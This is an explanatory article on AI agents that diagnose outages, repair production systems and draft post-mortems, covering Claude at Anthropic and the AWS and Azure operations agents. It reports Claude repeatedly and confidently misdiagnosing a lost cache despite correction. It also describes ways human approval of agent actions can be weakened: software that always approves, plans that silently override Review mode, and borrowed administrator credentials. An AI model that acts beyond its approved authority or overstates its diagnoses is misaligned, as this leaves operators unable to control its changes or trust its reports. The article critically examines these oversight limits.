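# AI agents in incident response: diagnosing outages, repairing production systems and drafting post-mortems

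## How production incidents are handled, and what an AI agent adds

Incident response means noticing that an online service has failed, restoring it, and finding out why it failed. In larger companies, most of this work falls to site reliability engineers (SREs), a profession that grew out of a team Google formed in 2003, and to the developers who wrote the software. They take turns as the on-call engineer, who is alerted at any hour when the service fails and is responsible for restoring it. Since about 2024, companies have started to hand parts of this job to AI agents, which vendors often sell under the name "AI SRE".

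Production is the live system that serves real users, as opposed to the copies developers use for testing. A service-level objective is a measurable target for that system, such as answering 99.9% of requests without error. Such a target allows for some failure. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's 2016 handbook on site reliability engineering, equates 99.9% uptime with about nine hours of downtime a year. An incident is a period in which the service misses its objective or is at credible risk of missing it. Engineers monitor production through telemetry, the records a running system produces: metrics (numbers over time, such as memory use), logs (messages about single events) and traces (the path of one request through the services that handle it).

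### From the alert to the post-mortem

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, explains the vocabulary with an invented failure in a payment service. The service's team releases a new version that keeps objects in a cache, a part of memory for data the program may need again, with no limit on the cache's size. As memory fills up, the garbage collector, the routine that frees memory, runs more and more often, and the service stalls while it runs. Payment calls become slow. The checkout service waits too long for an answer and sends its calls again, and these retries add traffic to the already overloaded payment service. Response times climb until the service misses its objective, and customers abandon their orders.

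Both parts of this chain are self-reinforcing. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* calls the memory part a "GC death spiral". Garbage collection (GC) takes processor time, which slows requests, so more of them are in progress at once and use more memory, which creates more work for the collector. Retries can make an overload of one per cent grow until machines crash. If a service can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100, it rejects 100. A second later, callers resend those 100 on top of the usual 10,100, so the service rejects 200, and then 300 the second after that.

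An automatic rule alerts the on-call engineer that checkout is slow, which is a symptom. Google distinguishes symptoms (what is broken) from causes (why it is broken), and adds that the same problem can be a cause to one person and a symptom to another. Here, slow payment calls are the cause of the checkout team's problem, but the payment team still has to explain why the calls are slow. Symptoms can also mislead an engineer. Traffic to the payment service has gone up, and someone who looked only at that graph could wrongly blame a rush of customers.

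The engineer first judges how serious the problem is and who should deal with it, a step called triage. In a large outage, Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises making the service work as well as it can before looking for the cause, while saving logs and other evidence for later. Any action that restores service is a mitigation, whether or not it removes the cause. Google's *Practices* gives as examples temporarily switching off some features and sending traffic to a working copy of the service.

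Restarting the payment service is a mitigation of this kind. It empties the memory and stops the stalls, and response times may recover quickly. But the restarted service runs the same version, whose cache still has no size limit, so the memory immediately begins to fill again. Google lists the garbage-collection spiral among the cases where a restart helps, but says engineers should first identify the source of the failure, then restart slowly, starting on a small scale, and make sure that the load does not simply move elsewhere.

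A rollback returns the service to its previous version, which removes the unbounded cache itself. The incident may still continue after the rollback, because callers that keep resending requests can keep the service overloaded after the original trigger has gone. Engineers may have to cut traffic sharply until the retries stop. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when the service meets its objective again and the queues of waiting work have returned to an acceptable state. The time to recovery runs from the start or detection of an incident until service is back, and its average over many incidents is the mean time to recovery (MTTR).

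Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the causal chain on which an operator could have acted, which in the payment failure was the configuration of the release. It need not be the first event or the component with the most abnormal metrics. Google defines it as a defect whose removal gives confidence that the same thing will not happen again in the same way. An incident can have several root causes. A reviewer of the payment failure might add that checkout retried without a limit, and that nobody had load-tested the new version for long enough to see its memory use climb. Two competent investigators can therefore give different answers, which makes it harder to mark an agent's answer right or wrong.

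After service returns, the team writes a post-mortem, a report on what went wrong, how the engineers found and fixed it, and what will prevent a repeat. For the payment service, the preventive changes might be a limit on the cache's size and an alert on memory growth. Researchers usually divide an incident into detection, triage, localisation, diagnosis, mitigation and learning. Localisation means naming the component where the fault began, and diagnosis means explaining how the fault caused the failure. A tool can do one stage well and the next badly. For example, it might correctly name the payment service as the source but wrongly blame a surge of customers. The remedy it would then suggest, adding servers, would only postpone the next stall.

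### From fixed pipelines to agents

Between the alert and the rollback lies the investigation, where most of the research on language models in operations is concentrated. Google describes a good human investigation as a cycle of guessing and testing. The engineer looks at the telemetry, lists possible causes, and picks a test whose result would rule some of them out. Recent changes are a good place to begin, because a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. Tests can deceive, too: a database may fail to answer an engineer's laptop because a firewall blocks the laptop, while the application reaches it without trouble. (These chapters predate the agents; a completely rewritten edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, the handbook they come from, now covers the impact of AI as well.)

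Software has helped with this for years under the name AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations). Early tools turned telemetry into a score or a label, such as a warning that memory use looked abnormal. Later ones added a map of which service calls which, and used it to rank the components most likely to contain the fault. Zhao and colleagues count these as two generations. Most tools in both follow a fixed sequence, running a predefined model on prepared data and giving an engineer a score or a ranked list to work from. In the payment incident, such a tool might rank the payment service first and checkout second. It would not then check what the payment team had released that afternoon unless its designers had built that step in for every incident. The older tools are cheap and fast, and Zhao and colleagues still recommend specialised models over language models for scoring telemetry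 at high frequency.

An operations agent chooses its next query based on what it has just found. If it sees slow payment calls, it can request traces. If the traces point to several services, it can request recent deployments, and if it still can't identify the cause, it can stop and call a person. Not every language model used in incident response works this way. *EviRCA* (2026), a paper on finding root causes in systems built from many small services, distinguishes models that read past incident reports and write summaries or suggestions from agents that decide which telemetry to inspect, often write code to inspect it, and use the results to decide what to inspect next.

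Birol Yildiz, chief executive of iLert, a German company that sells such an agent, made the practical case for it in the Software Engineering Radio interview *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*. He said that runbooks, the written instructions for known kinds of incident, go out of date, and that no runbook exists for a new kind of incident. He has a product to sell, but his point about new incidents applies to any fixed procedure.

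### The loop, step by step

Zhao and colleagues write the agent's decision at time *t* as

$$d_t \sim \pi(O_{0:t}, G_t, K_t, B_t, T, P), \qquad a_t \in A_t^{\text{allowed}} \text{ whenever } d_t = a_t$$

π is the agent's decision rule. Its inputs are everything the agent has observed so far (*O*), the map of dependencies between services (*G*), background knowledge such as runbooks and old incidents (*K*), the agent's current view of the candidate causes (*B*), the tools it can call (*T*) and the policies and permissions that bind it (*P*). The decision *d* may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation to a person, or a decision to stop. The sign ~ means the agent draws *d* from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same incident can produce different decisions. The right-hand half restricts actions to the set that the agent may carry out without a new human decision.

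In the payment incident, the loop could start with the agent gathering evidence such as the alert, the response-time graph and the map of services around checkout. The agent would record each fact with its service, version, time interval, normal value for comparison and source. Without these details, it could compare the old version's memory curve with the new version's response times and reach a confident but worthless conclusion.

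The agent then writes down competing hypotheses. The new release may be running out of memory, there may really be many more customers than usual, or the database behind the payment service may be slow. The agent records the evidence for and against each hypothesis so that it doesn't base every later query on an early plausible explanation.

The choice of query matters more than the number of queries. Checking response times again would be useless, since all the hypotheses predict slow responses. Comparing the number of payment calls with the number of separate orders is better, because a rush of customers raises both while retries raise only the calls. Suppose orders are flat and calls have doubled. The agent now considers a customer rush less likely and checks memory use by software version. Memory use has climbed only on machines running the new release, starting in the hour it was deployed.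 A trace shows that the database is responding promptly.

Now the agent can act, escalate or stop. If it has permission, it rolls back the release and then checks response times and queues, because the rollback has changed both the system and the evidence. Otherwise, it proposes the rollback to the engineer. If the payment service had never recorded its memory use, the agent should request that measurement or say that the evidence cannot distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. It may still have been useful by ruling out an explanation or showing that a tempting repair would be unsafe.

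An incident at iLert began with a security fix. The company's customers can publish status pages with live figures, such as response times, which iLert fetches from the customer's monitoring tools. Security testers hired by iLert found that an attacker could misuse this feature to reach internal systems. iLert closed the hole with a network rule, but the rule was so broad that it also cut the feature off from its own database, and the figures went stale. According to Yildiz's account on Software Engineering Radio, the agent needs only a complaint that "metrics" have stopped working, even though many of iLert's internal services deal with metrics. Without a prescribed order of steps, it lists the running services, picks out likely candidates, reads their logs, finds one that cannot reach its database, and then searches recent deployments and code changes for a possible cause.

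This is a vendor's account of a favourable case. Yildiz also acknowledged that the agent can start in a wrong direction, find more evidence that seems to fit, and get stuck. He said competitors address this by pursuing two, three or four hypotheses in parallel, but iLert wants to improve its single best guess first. When asked for an example of a wrong diagnosis, he had no specific one from a customer.

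Speed is the other attraction. iLert aims to finish the analysis within four minutes of the alert. It estimates that a well-organised team takes about two minutes to acknowledge an alert and that the engineer takes another two to reach a laptop. Some analyses take ten minutes, and the company cannot measure the accuracy of its analyses well because customers rarely press the button to rate them.

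### What the agent is connected to

How well the loop works depends on what the agent can access. Telemetry shows it what is happening, and deployment records show what changed shortly before. With access to the code repository, it can read the change itself and, in the payment case, find the cache without a limit. Runbooks and records of past incidents supply known remedies, though an old remedy can become dangerous after engineers rebuild the system it was written for. The agent can use the cloud platform's interfaces to see which machines run which version and, if its credentials allow, restart them or roll them back. Many products reach these systems through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic published for connecting agents to outside tools.

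An engineer who has heard complaints but received no alert can describe the problem to iLert's agent in a chat. The agent also keeps notes in plain text files. Yildiz's example of something it might note was a service that sometimes crashes at midnight because scheduled jobs push it to its limits, the kind of thing a whole team knows but has never written down. Because logs can be enormous, the agent often passes the log search to a sub-agent, a second run of the model with its own working memory, which returns only the useful findings.

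An agent's access also depends on how the company runs its software. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, an agent can usually inspect and restart individual copies of a service. With serverless functions, where a cloud provider manages the machines, there is generally no individual copy to restart, and the decisive evidence may be in the provider's systems.

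### Five levels of authority

Write access is permission to change a system, not just read its state. Zhao and colleagues grade AI systems by authority level, which is the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. The table applies their five levels to the payment incident.

| Level | One permitted act | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Rank the payment, checkout and database services by suspicion, from data that someone supplies | Interpret the ranking and act |
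| L1, copilot | Summarise the alert and recommend a rollback | Select the evidence and carry out every step |
| L2, read-only investigator | Query memory use by version, then look up deployments, on its own initiative | Approve the conclusion and make all changes |
| L3, supervised operator | Roll back this release after an engineer has approved it | Authorise each change |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Roll back this release without asking, because the team approved such rollbacks in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions |

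The same rollback can occur at L3 or L4, but the levels differ in when a person agreed to it and whether that person had seen the incident. In the survey's scheme, an L4 agent may take only reversible actions. This would normally exclude a database migration, which moves data to a new structure or place and is often hard to undo.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), another survey, divides the levels of autonomy differently. It has four levels and defines each as a contract that lists the allowed tools, the required evidence and the checks. The lowest level is a read-only copilot that may search, summarise and suggest queries. Vendors use "copilot" and "autonomous" even more loosely, so it is safer to judge an agent by what it is allowed to do than by its label.

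An agent's authority is separate from the model's ability because the operator sets it through credentials and policy. iLert's agent uses the same model whether it has read-only keys, which let it investigate, or broader keys, which also let it change the Kubernetes cluster once an engineer has clicked to approve. Systems with plenty of authority and hardly any ability existed before language models. Google's cluster manager, Borg, restarts programs that fail a health check without diagnosing the cause. Google explains that this can keep an overloaded service down, with half of the programs still starting up and Borg about to kill the other half for being slow. Temporarily switching off the health checks may let the service settle.

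An agent's ability should affect how much authority an operator grants it, but so should the harm its mistakes can do. A wrong diagnosis on a screen wastes some minutes and an engineer may catch it, whereas a wrong change alters production and can destroy the evidence that would have exposed the error. A record of correct diagnoses is also weak evidence that the agent's repairs restore service without side effects. Zhao and colleagues want to see evidence about the repairs themselves before anyone raises the agent's level of authority. Of the 22 systems built on language models that they audited, only two exercised write access. Yildiz demonstrates iLert's agent finding the cause, updating the status page and applying the fix with no person involved, but he warns the audience not to try it at home.

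## Anthropic's engineers use Claude on Claude's own outages

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London software conference on 17 March 2026, Alex Palcuie described how his reliability team at Anthropic uses Claude, the company's family of language models, when the service that runs those models fails. Since January, he had been turning to Claude before his monitoring dashboards, but he said it had not taken over the on-call work. Although Anthropic's engineers have unlimited use of Claude and sit near the researchers who train it, the company was still hiring reliability engineers in London, Dublin and the United States.

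The talk is one engineer's account of a few incidents he picked, with no count of how often Claude was right. He shortened the conversations he showed and removed confidential details. His success stories deserve some caution, since his employer sells the product. The failures are more credible, because he had little reason to exaggerate them. He told QCon London (2026) that the model sometimes finds a problem faster than a person can and sometimes "feels like an overconfident junior". *SRE for AI and AI for SRE*, by his colleague Todd Underwood (2025), divides operations work into tasks that models do well and tasks where human expertise remains critical.

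Palcuie divides incident response into steps using a US Air Force scheme in which a pilot repeatedly observes, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. He calls Claude superhuman at observing, but his main example of its failures comes from orienting.

### The errors on New Year's Eve

On 31 December 2025, with few people at work, the service for Claude Opus 4.5 began returning more "500" errors, which a web server sends when something inside it has failed. Palcuie opened Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands and database queries. He did not say which model it was using. He had already written a file for it explaining how a request travels from the servers at the edge of the network, through those that check quotas, to the machines that run the model. A second file, shared across the company, listed the important tables in its data warehouse.

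Claude's first query took seconds and traced the errors to an unhandled exception (a failure the program had no code to deal with) in the image-processing code. Claude then found the relevant lines in the codebase. That code had been live for weeks, but nobody had triggered the bug until that night. Claude examined several failing requests and found that the bug appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images.

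Palcuie would have stopped around there and passed the bug to the team that owns the code. Claude instead looked up who was sending the requests. About 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images, and all had started at roughly the same time that evening. Claude then found some 4,000 accounts with the same email provider and the same pattern of address, created at a rate of nine a minute. The other 3,800 had sent no requests since 28 December. Claude told Palcuie that this was fraud and that he should stop looking at the errors.

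Palcuie says he would not have called in the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve without Claude's diagnosis. His story ends with the diagnosis, so what the team confirmed is unknown. Still, 200 new accounts that all send the same odd number of images are hard to explain without coordination. There was also a real bug, which someone still had to fix. Claude found out why it had surfaced that night by running several quick queries that a busy engineer would probably have skipped.

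Claude had another, narrower success when programs written in Rust were crashing in Anthropic's production system. While Palcuie read through the logs by hand, a colleague who had joined the team two or three months earlier and had no on-call training yet had Claude Code analyze them. It found the file, the line number and the failed check before Palcuie had finished two pages. It then counted the crashes over time and found them on two independent hardware platforms, so Palcuie didn't have to ask the cloud providers whether their machines were at fault. He described this as gathering signals quickly, not yet as reasoning about the cause.

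### A lost cache that looks like a rush of users

Understanding the failure requires knowing how a language model produces text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which stay the same as the text grows. The servers save these in a key-value (KV) cache. Without it, they would have processed the first token a thousand times by the time they reached the thousandth. Processing the whole prompt and filling the cache is called prefill. After that, the model can generate its answer without reprocessing the prompt.

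The cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. When it is lost, the servers suddenly have to run prefill again for many prompts, and nobody has set aside the computing power for that. According to Palcuie, this happens to Claude quite often. He showed a graph of such an incident, on which requests roughly double at the moment errors appear and then both lines fall together. (The published transcript labels the first line "filter requests", which is probably a mishearing of "prefill requests".)

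Every time he asked Claude to explain a graph like this, it answered that request volume had gone up, the service was short of capacity and he should add servers. He had corrected it six or seven times. He said new team members are drawn to the same explanation.

Palcuie did not spell out which evidence would have exposed the mistake. The following reconstruction is based on the mechanism he described and is not part of his talk. Suppose that

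$$P = N + R$$

where *P* is the number of prefills the servers run each minute, *N* is the number of prompts arriving from users, and *R* is the number of prompts the servers must process again because the cache has gone. Normally *R* is close to zero. With 10,000 prompts arriving a minute, the servers run about 10,000 prefills. If the number of users doubles, *N* rises to 20,000 and so does *P*. If the cache is lost instead, *N* can stay at 10,000 while *R* jumps from zero to 10,000, and *P* is again 20,000.

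The graph therefore looks the same in both cases. The servers are overloaded, errors begin as the load jumps, and both fall once the rush ends or the servers have rebuilt the cache. Busy processors and slow responses would also fit both explanations. Claude was partly right, since the servers had too little capacity for the work, but it wrongly assumed that the extra work came from extra users.

The engineer can test that assumption by counting requests at the edge of the network, where they arrive from users. If arrivals have doubled, there is a rush. If they are flat while prefills have doubled, the extra work started inside the system. Retries complicate this comparison because they raise *N* even when the cache was at fault. The engineer should therefore count distinct requests, or look at the moments before the first errors.

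The cache's hit rate, the share of prompt text that the servers can reuse, is another way to tell the explanations apart. It should fall sharply when the cache is lost and stay fairly level in an ordinary rush of requests. A very large rush might push older entries out of the cache, so it matters whether the hit rate fell before or after the load rose.

Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code*, published in April 2026, says the Claude Code team has alerts on the hit rate of its prompt cache and treats drops as incidents. The cache keeps processed text from one turn of a conversation to the next. Without it, the service would reprocess the full history on every turn, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*.

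An incident at another company shows how much broken prompt caching can increase processing and spending. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) of LiteLLM, whose software relays requests to language models, reported that two faulty versions of it broke prompt caching for some customers in July 2026. Hit rates in established sessions fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending rose two- to threefold for the same usage. If those rates count tokens, the share of prompt text needing full processing rose from about 10% to between 55% and 75%. Requests kept succeeding, so the fault was visible only in the hit rate and the bill.

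Adding servers, the wrong remedy in Palcuie's case, could also have seemed to work. Extra servers can handle reprocessed prompts as well as new ones, so the errors might well have fallen. An agent that checked only the error rate would then have taken the drop as proof of its diagnosis, even though the cache was still broken. Palcuie advises fixing the cache and perhaps salvaging some of it.

He can write the correction into CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, and Claude then handles this particular situation. But he expects it to confuse correlation with cause in "the other 99 situations", so he concludes that language models can't be trusted with incident response. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one recurring mistake. Tests that measure how often agents find the true cause are better evidence of how common such mistakes are. The example does show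 that a model can be given the relevant graph, be corrected repeatedly, and still make the same error the next time.

His working habits allow for this. He gives Claude the time window of an incident and a curated list of recent changes across the company, and Claude quickly picks out deployments that might be responsible. When Claude says it has found the root cause, he treats the answer as one of perhaps three possible causes. If the possible cause is a release that is easy to roll back, he rolls it back and checks whether the errors fall. A fall in errors after a rollback is stronger evidence than a correlation on a graph.

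### Diagnoses with newer models

Anthropic has released several models since the talk, including Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in June and Opus 5 in July, according to Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026). Anthropic has also published more favourable accounts of Claude as an investigator.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, the programs that train new models. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it had isolated the cause, an obscure debugging option, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally take two to three days.

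Claude correctly identified the cause of the training crash, and its method was sound. If only one setting changes and the crash appears or disappears with it, other explanations are unlikely. Claude could also repeat the crash as often as it needed to, whereas repeating the cache incidents would mean breaking the cache of a live service again. The training crash is good evidence that Claude can run a careful experiment, but it doesn't show whether a newer model would still misread Palcuie's graph.

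The other account, Anthropic's *Claude on call* by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, concerns continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of code before it reaches production. It describes how Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in the chat program Slack, became the first responder to CI failures. One night a colleague told Malhotra that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch that enables new behaviour without a new release, and that it would be safe to turn the flag off. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude reported that the error rate was back to normal.

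Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The article gives no figure for how many of those analyses were correct, and Malhotra acknowledges that Claude "doesn’t always get it right the first time". Claude's fixes are mostly code changes that the on-call engineer reviews. A separate agent, running with Malhotra's own permissions, has more freedom and automatically raises or lowers the share of traffic that a new feature receives.

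The article promotes a product and includes setup instructions. An agent's mistakes also do less harm in CI than in the service Palcuie looks after, because a broken test system delays Anthropic's engineers but does not cut off its customers.

### Post-mortems and missing history

Palcuie used to hate writing post-mortems. He now gives Claude the incident's Slack channel, a transcript of the video call and a template, and gets a readable draft that he describes as 80% of the story. The draft is weakest on causes, because Claude tends to settle on one, such as a release or a code change, where Palcuie sees many contributing factors, including the company processes that let the release do damage.

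Anthropic's own failures have also had deeper causes of this kind. In September 2025 the company published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on three bugs that had intermittently made Claude's answers worse. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes its explanation of why the bugs were hard to investigate. The company's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules made users' reports harder to investigate. A draft that named only the three bugs would have left out the tests and the privacy rules, both of which the company could change.

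Some of the missing knowledge is not written down anywhere. In a ten-year-old system, for example, Claude does not know why nobody ever tested the backup database, and no chat log from the night of the incident will contain the reason. Palcuie warns that when drafts circulate without review, a company gradually loses track of what really happened. His team tells Claude to insert a to-do note for a person wherever it is unsure, and does not treat a post-mortem as official until someone has resolved every note. This only catches the doubts that Claude flags, and it showed no doubt in the cache incidents.

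On Malhotra's team, Claude automatically adds each resolved incident, with its root cause and fix, to a file of lessons that it reads at the start of every new investigation. If Claude recorded a lost cache as a shortage of capacity, it would begin the next investigation with the same error. The team keeps its instructions, including the lessons, in a shared repository where colleagues can correct them, but someone has to notice the mistake first. Claude also records lessons from people's mistakes. After Malhotra based an assumption on a configuration file without checking the metrics, Claude added the advice to "query the data first, then theorize", which would also have helped it with the lost cache.

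### Skill and complexity

Palcuie said he had no settled answer to what an engineer learns when Claude finds the error and the engineer approves its suggested rollback, which works. Senior responders are good because they have been through bad incidents. Juniors practise on the easy ones, which an agent would take over first, so they may be unprepared for a large incident that the model can't solve. He also worries that engineers will have less reason to fix an underlying fault if it no longer keeps waking them up. These are worries rather than findings, but his story about the Rust crashes fits them, since the newcomer got the answer without learning to read the logs.

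His last concern was that cheaper operations could lead to more complicated software. He drew on the Jevons paradox, the observation that total consumption of a resource may rise when it becomes cheaper to use. If software is easier to write and repair, companies will write more of it, and there will be more ways for it to break. By June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Malhotra argues that only agents can keep a CI system running at that volume.

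Palcuie also raised the opposite possibility, that agents could use large amounts of computing power to simplify systems, but called it a big if. Some evidence supports it. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The company also tested an automated Claude reviewer on its past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website.

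## Agents from Amazon, Microsoft and ResolveAI: what they connect to and what they may do

Anthropic's engineers built their investigator from a general programming agent and some files of notes, but most companies would rather buy one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power, both sell an operations agent for the systems their customers run. AWS made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026 (AWS, 2026). Microsoft's agent is called the Azure SRE Agent. Start-ups such as ResolveAI compete with both.

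Customers use the vendors' manuals to configure these products, so the manuals are good evidence of what the agents are allowed to do, but much weaker evidence of how often the agents are right.

### From an alarm to a repair plan

AWS DevOps Agent starts by building a map of the customer's system. According to Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026), it discovers resources automatically and updates the map as they change. When AWS Fundamentals, a website about AWS, connected its own account with basic permissions, the agent found 1,239 relationships between resources. AWS's *What's new*, the product's change log, lists two maps added in June 2026, one of which services and packages depend on one another and one of the stages a release passes through on its way to production.

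An alarm can start an investigation without anyone typing a question. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how this works for a network firewall. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, raises an alarm and sends a notification, which triggers a small program. The program signs the alarm with a secret key and sends it to the agent's webhook, a web address that accepts messages from other software. PagerDuty, which many companies use to alert on-call engineers, and similar products can start an investigation in the same way.

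The agent then reads the firewall's logs and rules, the records of network traffic, the routing tables and CloudTrail, which records who changed what in AWS. In one of AWS's examples, the firewall blocks traffic because of a list of forbidden domains. The agent matches the disruption to the change that caused it and presents a plan for an engineer to review. AWS's other two examples, a wrongly ordered rule and a bad network route, are also configuration faults. Such faults suit the method because their cause is visible in the configuration, but a lost cache like the one that misled Claude may leave no trace there.

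The change log also records fixes to how the agent handles logs. On 28 May, AWS gave the agent a separate tool for calculating dates, so that its log queries would cover the period the engineer asked for. On 1 June, it fixed investigations that had been failing silently on very large logs. Both faults matter in an outage. For example, a query for the wrong hour can come back empty and look like proof that nothing went wrong.

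Azure SRE Agent finds and inspects resources through Azure's command-line tool, *az*, and reads telemetry from Azure's monitoring services. In an example from Microsoft, an engineer asks why an application started returning errors after its last deployment, and the agent compares deployments, configuration changes and telemetry to find the most likely cause.

Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* gives the example of a 3:47 a.m. alert about high memory use on a production service. The agent acknowledges the alert in PagerDuty and finds that memory use has climbed for two hours to 94%. It finds no recent deployment, but it has a note that a restart resolved a similar incident on 15 January. It proposes another restart and lists this evidence above Approve and Deny buttons. Once the engineer approves, the agent restarts the service, finds that memory use has fallen to 42% and reports the incident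 as resolved.

A restart is reasonable at that hour, but as with the payment service, it doesn't fix the cause. Memory use also climbed in January, which suggests a leak that will fill memory again. Almost any restart lowers memory use, so the 42% reading shows only that the command ran, not why memory had filled up. If the agent stores this as another success, it will be even more likely to propose a restart next time.

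### What AWS's agent may change

AWS used to advise customers to give the agent no permission to modify or delete anything. AWS says the role the agent uses to investigate, a set of permissions it takes on temporarily, is still read-only. On 25 August 2026, AWS added "directed actions", which let the agent make changes. Takayama (2026) tested them for the Japanese developer site Classmethod in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* and quoted the rules from AWS's guide.

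A customer first has to register a separate action role and then switch the feature on. AWS's ready-made policy for that role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), permits every action on every resource, except in nine services that manage accounts, identities and access. In those nine, it permits only eight kinds of lookup.

The agent never has all of this power at once. The rules that Takayama quotes amount to

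$$E = (R \cap S) \setminus D, \qquad S \subseteq L$$

*E* is what the agent can do at a given moment, and *R* is what the action role permits. *S* is a temporary policy that covers only the operation and resources an operator has just approved. AWS builds *S* from *L*, its list of supported actions. *D* contains the operations that the agent refuses even with approval. It won't delete resources or alter the boundaries that cap an identity's permissions. It also won't pass a role to another service, since that could indirectly give the agent more power.

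Takayama tried this on two deliberately broken demonstration systems. In one, Takayama had deleted the rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and wrote a plan that included restoring the rule, but it could not carry out that step, which was in *R* but not in *L*. In the other, the repair was to add a network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered. An engineer who relies on the agent at night should therefore expect to carry out some of its plans by hand.

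AWS offers no autonomous setting for directed actions, so an operator must approve each one. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes how the agent pauses until it receives APPROVED or REJECTED through an API. If a company wrote software that always returned APPROVED, actions would pass the approval step without human judgement.

The formula covers only changes to AWS resources. Customers can connect up to 500 outside tools to the agent, and since May they have been able to give it write access to the code-hosting service GitHub. They need to check separately what the agent can change through each tool.

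### What Microsoft's agent may change

Azure SRE Agent can do more. It can run any *az* command that its permissions allow, including commands that restart services, resize machines, change configurations and assign access rights to an identity. Microsoft blocks all delete and remove commands and all commands for Key Vault, where Azure customers store passwords and encryption keys. The agent also can't change any resource that the customer has locked as read-only. It can still take a service down without deleting anything, for example by making a bad configuration change.

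The agent normally acts under a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for software. This identity starts with permission to read, and the customer can add write permission for a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. If Azure refuses a command, the agent can ask to use an administrator's permissions. If the administrator agrees, the agent runs the command with their credentials and then returns to its own identity, according to Microsoft. For that command, the agent is limited only by the administrator's permissions, which could be far broader than anyone intended the agent to have.

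Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure's infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without asking, unless the customer adds separate rules for those tools.

A new agent starts in Review mode, which Microsoft recommends for production incidents. But the plans that tell the agent how to respond to incidents default to Autonomous, and a plan's setting overrides the agent's. An engineer could therefore see "Review" on the agent's settings page while the agent is restarting production services without approval. This can happen only if the agent has write permission. With read permission alone, it has to stop and ask an administrator, even under an autonomous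 plan.

In an earlier version of the documentation, Microsoft required approval for any action the agent took on a user's behalf. The company now suggests that customers watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch the ones they always approve to Autonomous. This only tests whether engineers agree with the agent. In the memory example, a tired engineer might approve every restart, and after a month the agent would be doing the restarts without approval and hiding the leak.

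### Announcements at re:Invent

AWS announced a successor, AWS Ops Agent, at its annual re:Invent conference in December 2026. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*, a report written by software, describes the agent as generally available and able to review changes before they reach production, investigate problems and resolve them. The report does not list the new agent's permissions, and the August rules for DevOps Agent may not all apply to it.

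AWS also showed a preview of Greenlight, which turns plain-language instructions into rules for agents. According to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), software can check these rules separately from the model. An operator might forbid restarts of the payment database during business hours, and the rule would hold even if the agent concluded that a restart was needed. ETV Bharat mentions uses in refunds, business data and workflows, so Greenlight's value in an outage is still unproven.

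Other companies used the conference to announce agents that work with AWS's or handle more of the incident. TMCnet's *New Relic Unveils Agent-to-Agent Integration with AWS DevOps Agent to Accelerate Incident* (2026) reports that New Relic, which sells monitoring software, connected its own team of agents to AWS DevOps Agent. New Relic's agents have data on how the application is behaving and AWS's has data on the infrastructure underneath, so together they can examine a fault in both. They can also pass on mistakes. If one agent reports a capacity shortage as a fact, the other may look for evidence of it and take busy servers as confirmation.

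NeuBird, a start-up, introduced Incident Command, which puts an agent in the role of the person who coordinates incident response. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, said the agent can build a security patch and help roll it out under the customer's approvals "in a matter of milliseconds to seconds". He was speaking to theCUBE, a paid media partner of the conference. Nobody can read and approve a patch in milliseconds, so at that speed the approval must be a policy that the customer set earlier.

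### SuperDRI follows the paths of past investigations

Microsoft's SuperDRI investigates incidents in the company's cloud databases. (A DRI, or designated responsible individual, is Microsoft's name for an on-call engineer.) It is meant to use old incident records to supply what a general-purpose model mostly lacks, which is information about how a particular company's engineers diagnose problems in their own databases. In *SuperDRI*, Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues describe a graph they built from more than 1,300 incidents over one year. Each of its more than 10,000 nodes represents an area of operations, a problem or an action. Links show that one problem causes another, that an action resolves a problem, or that engineers usually take one action after another.

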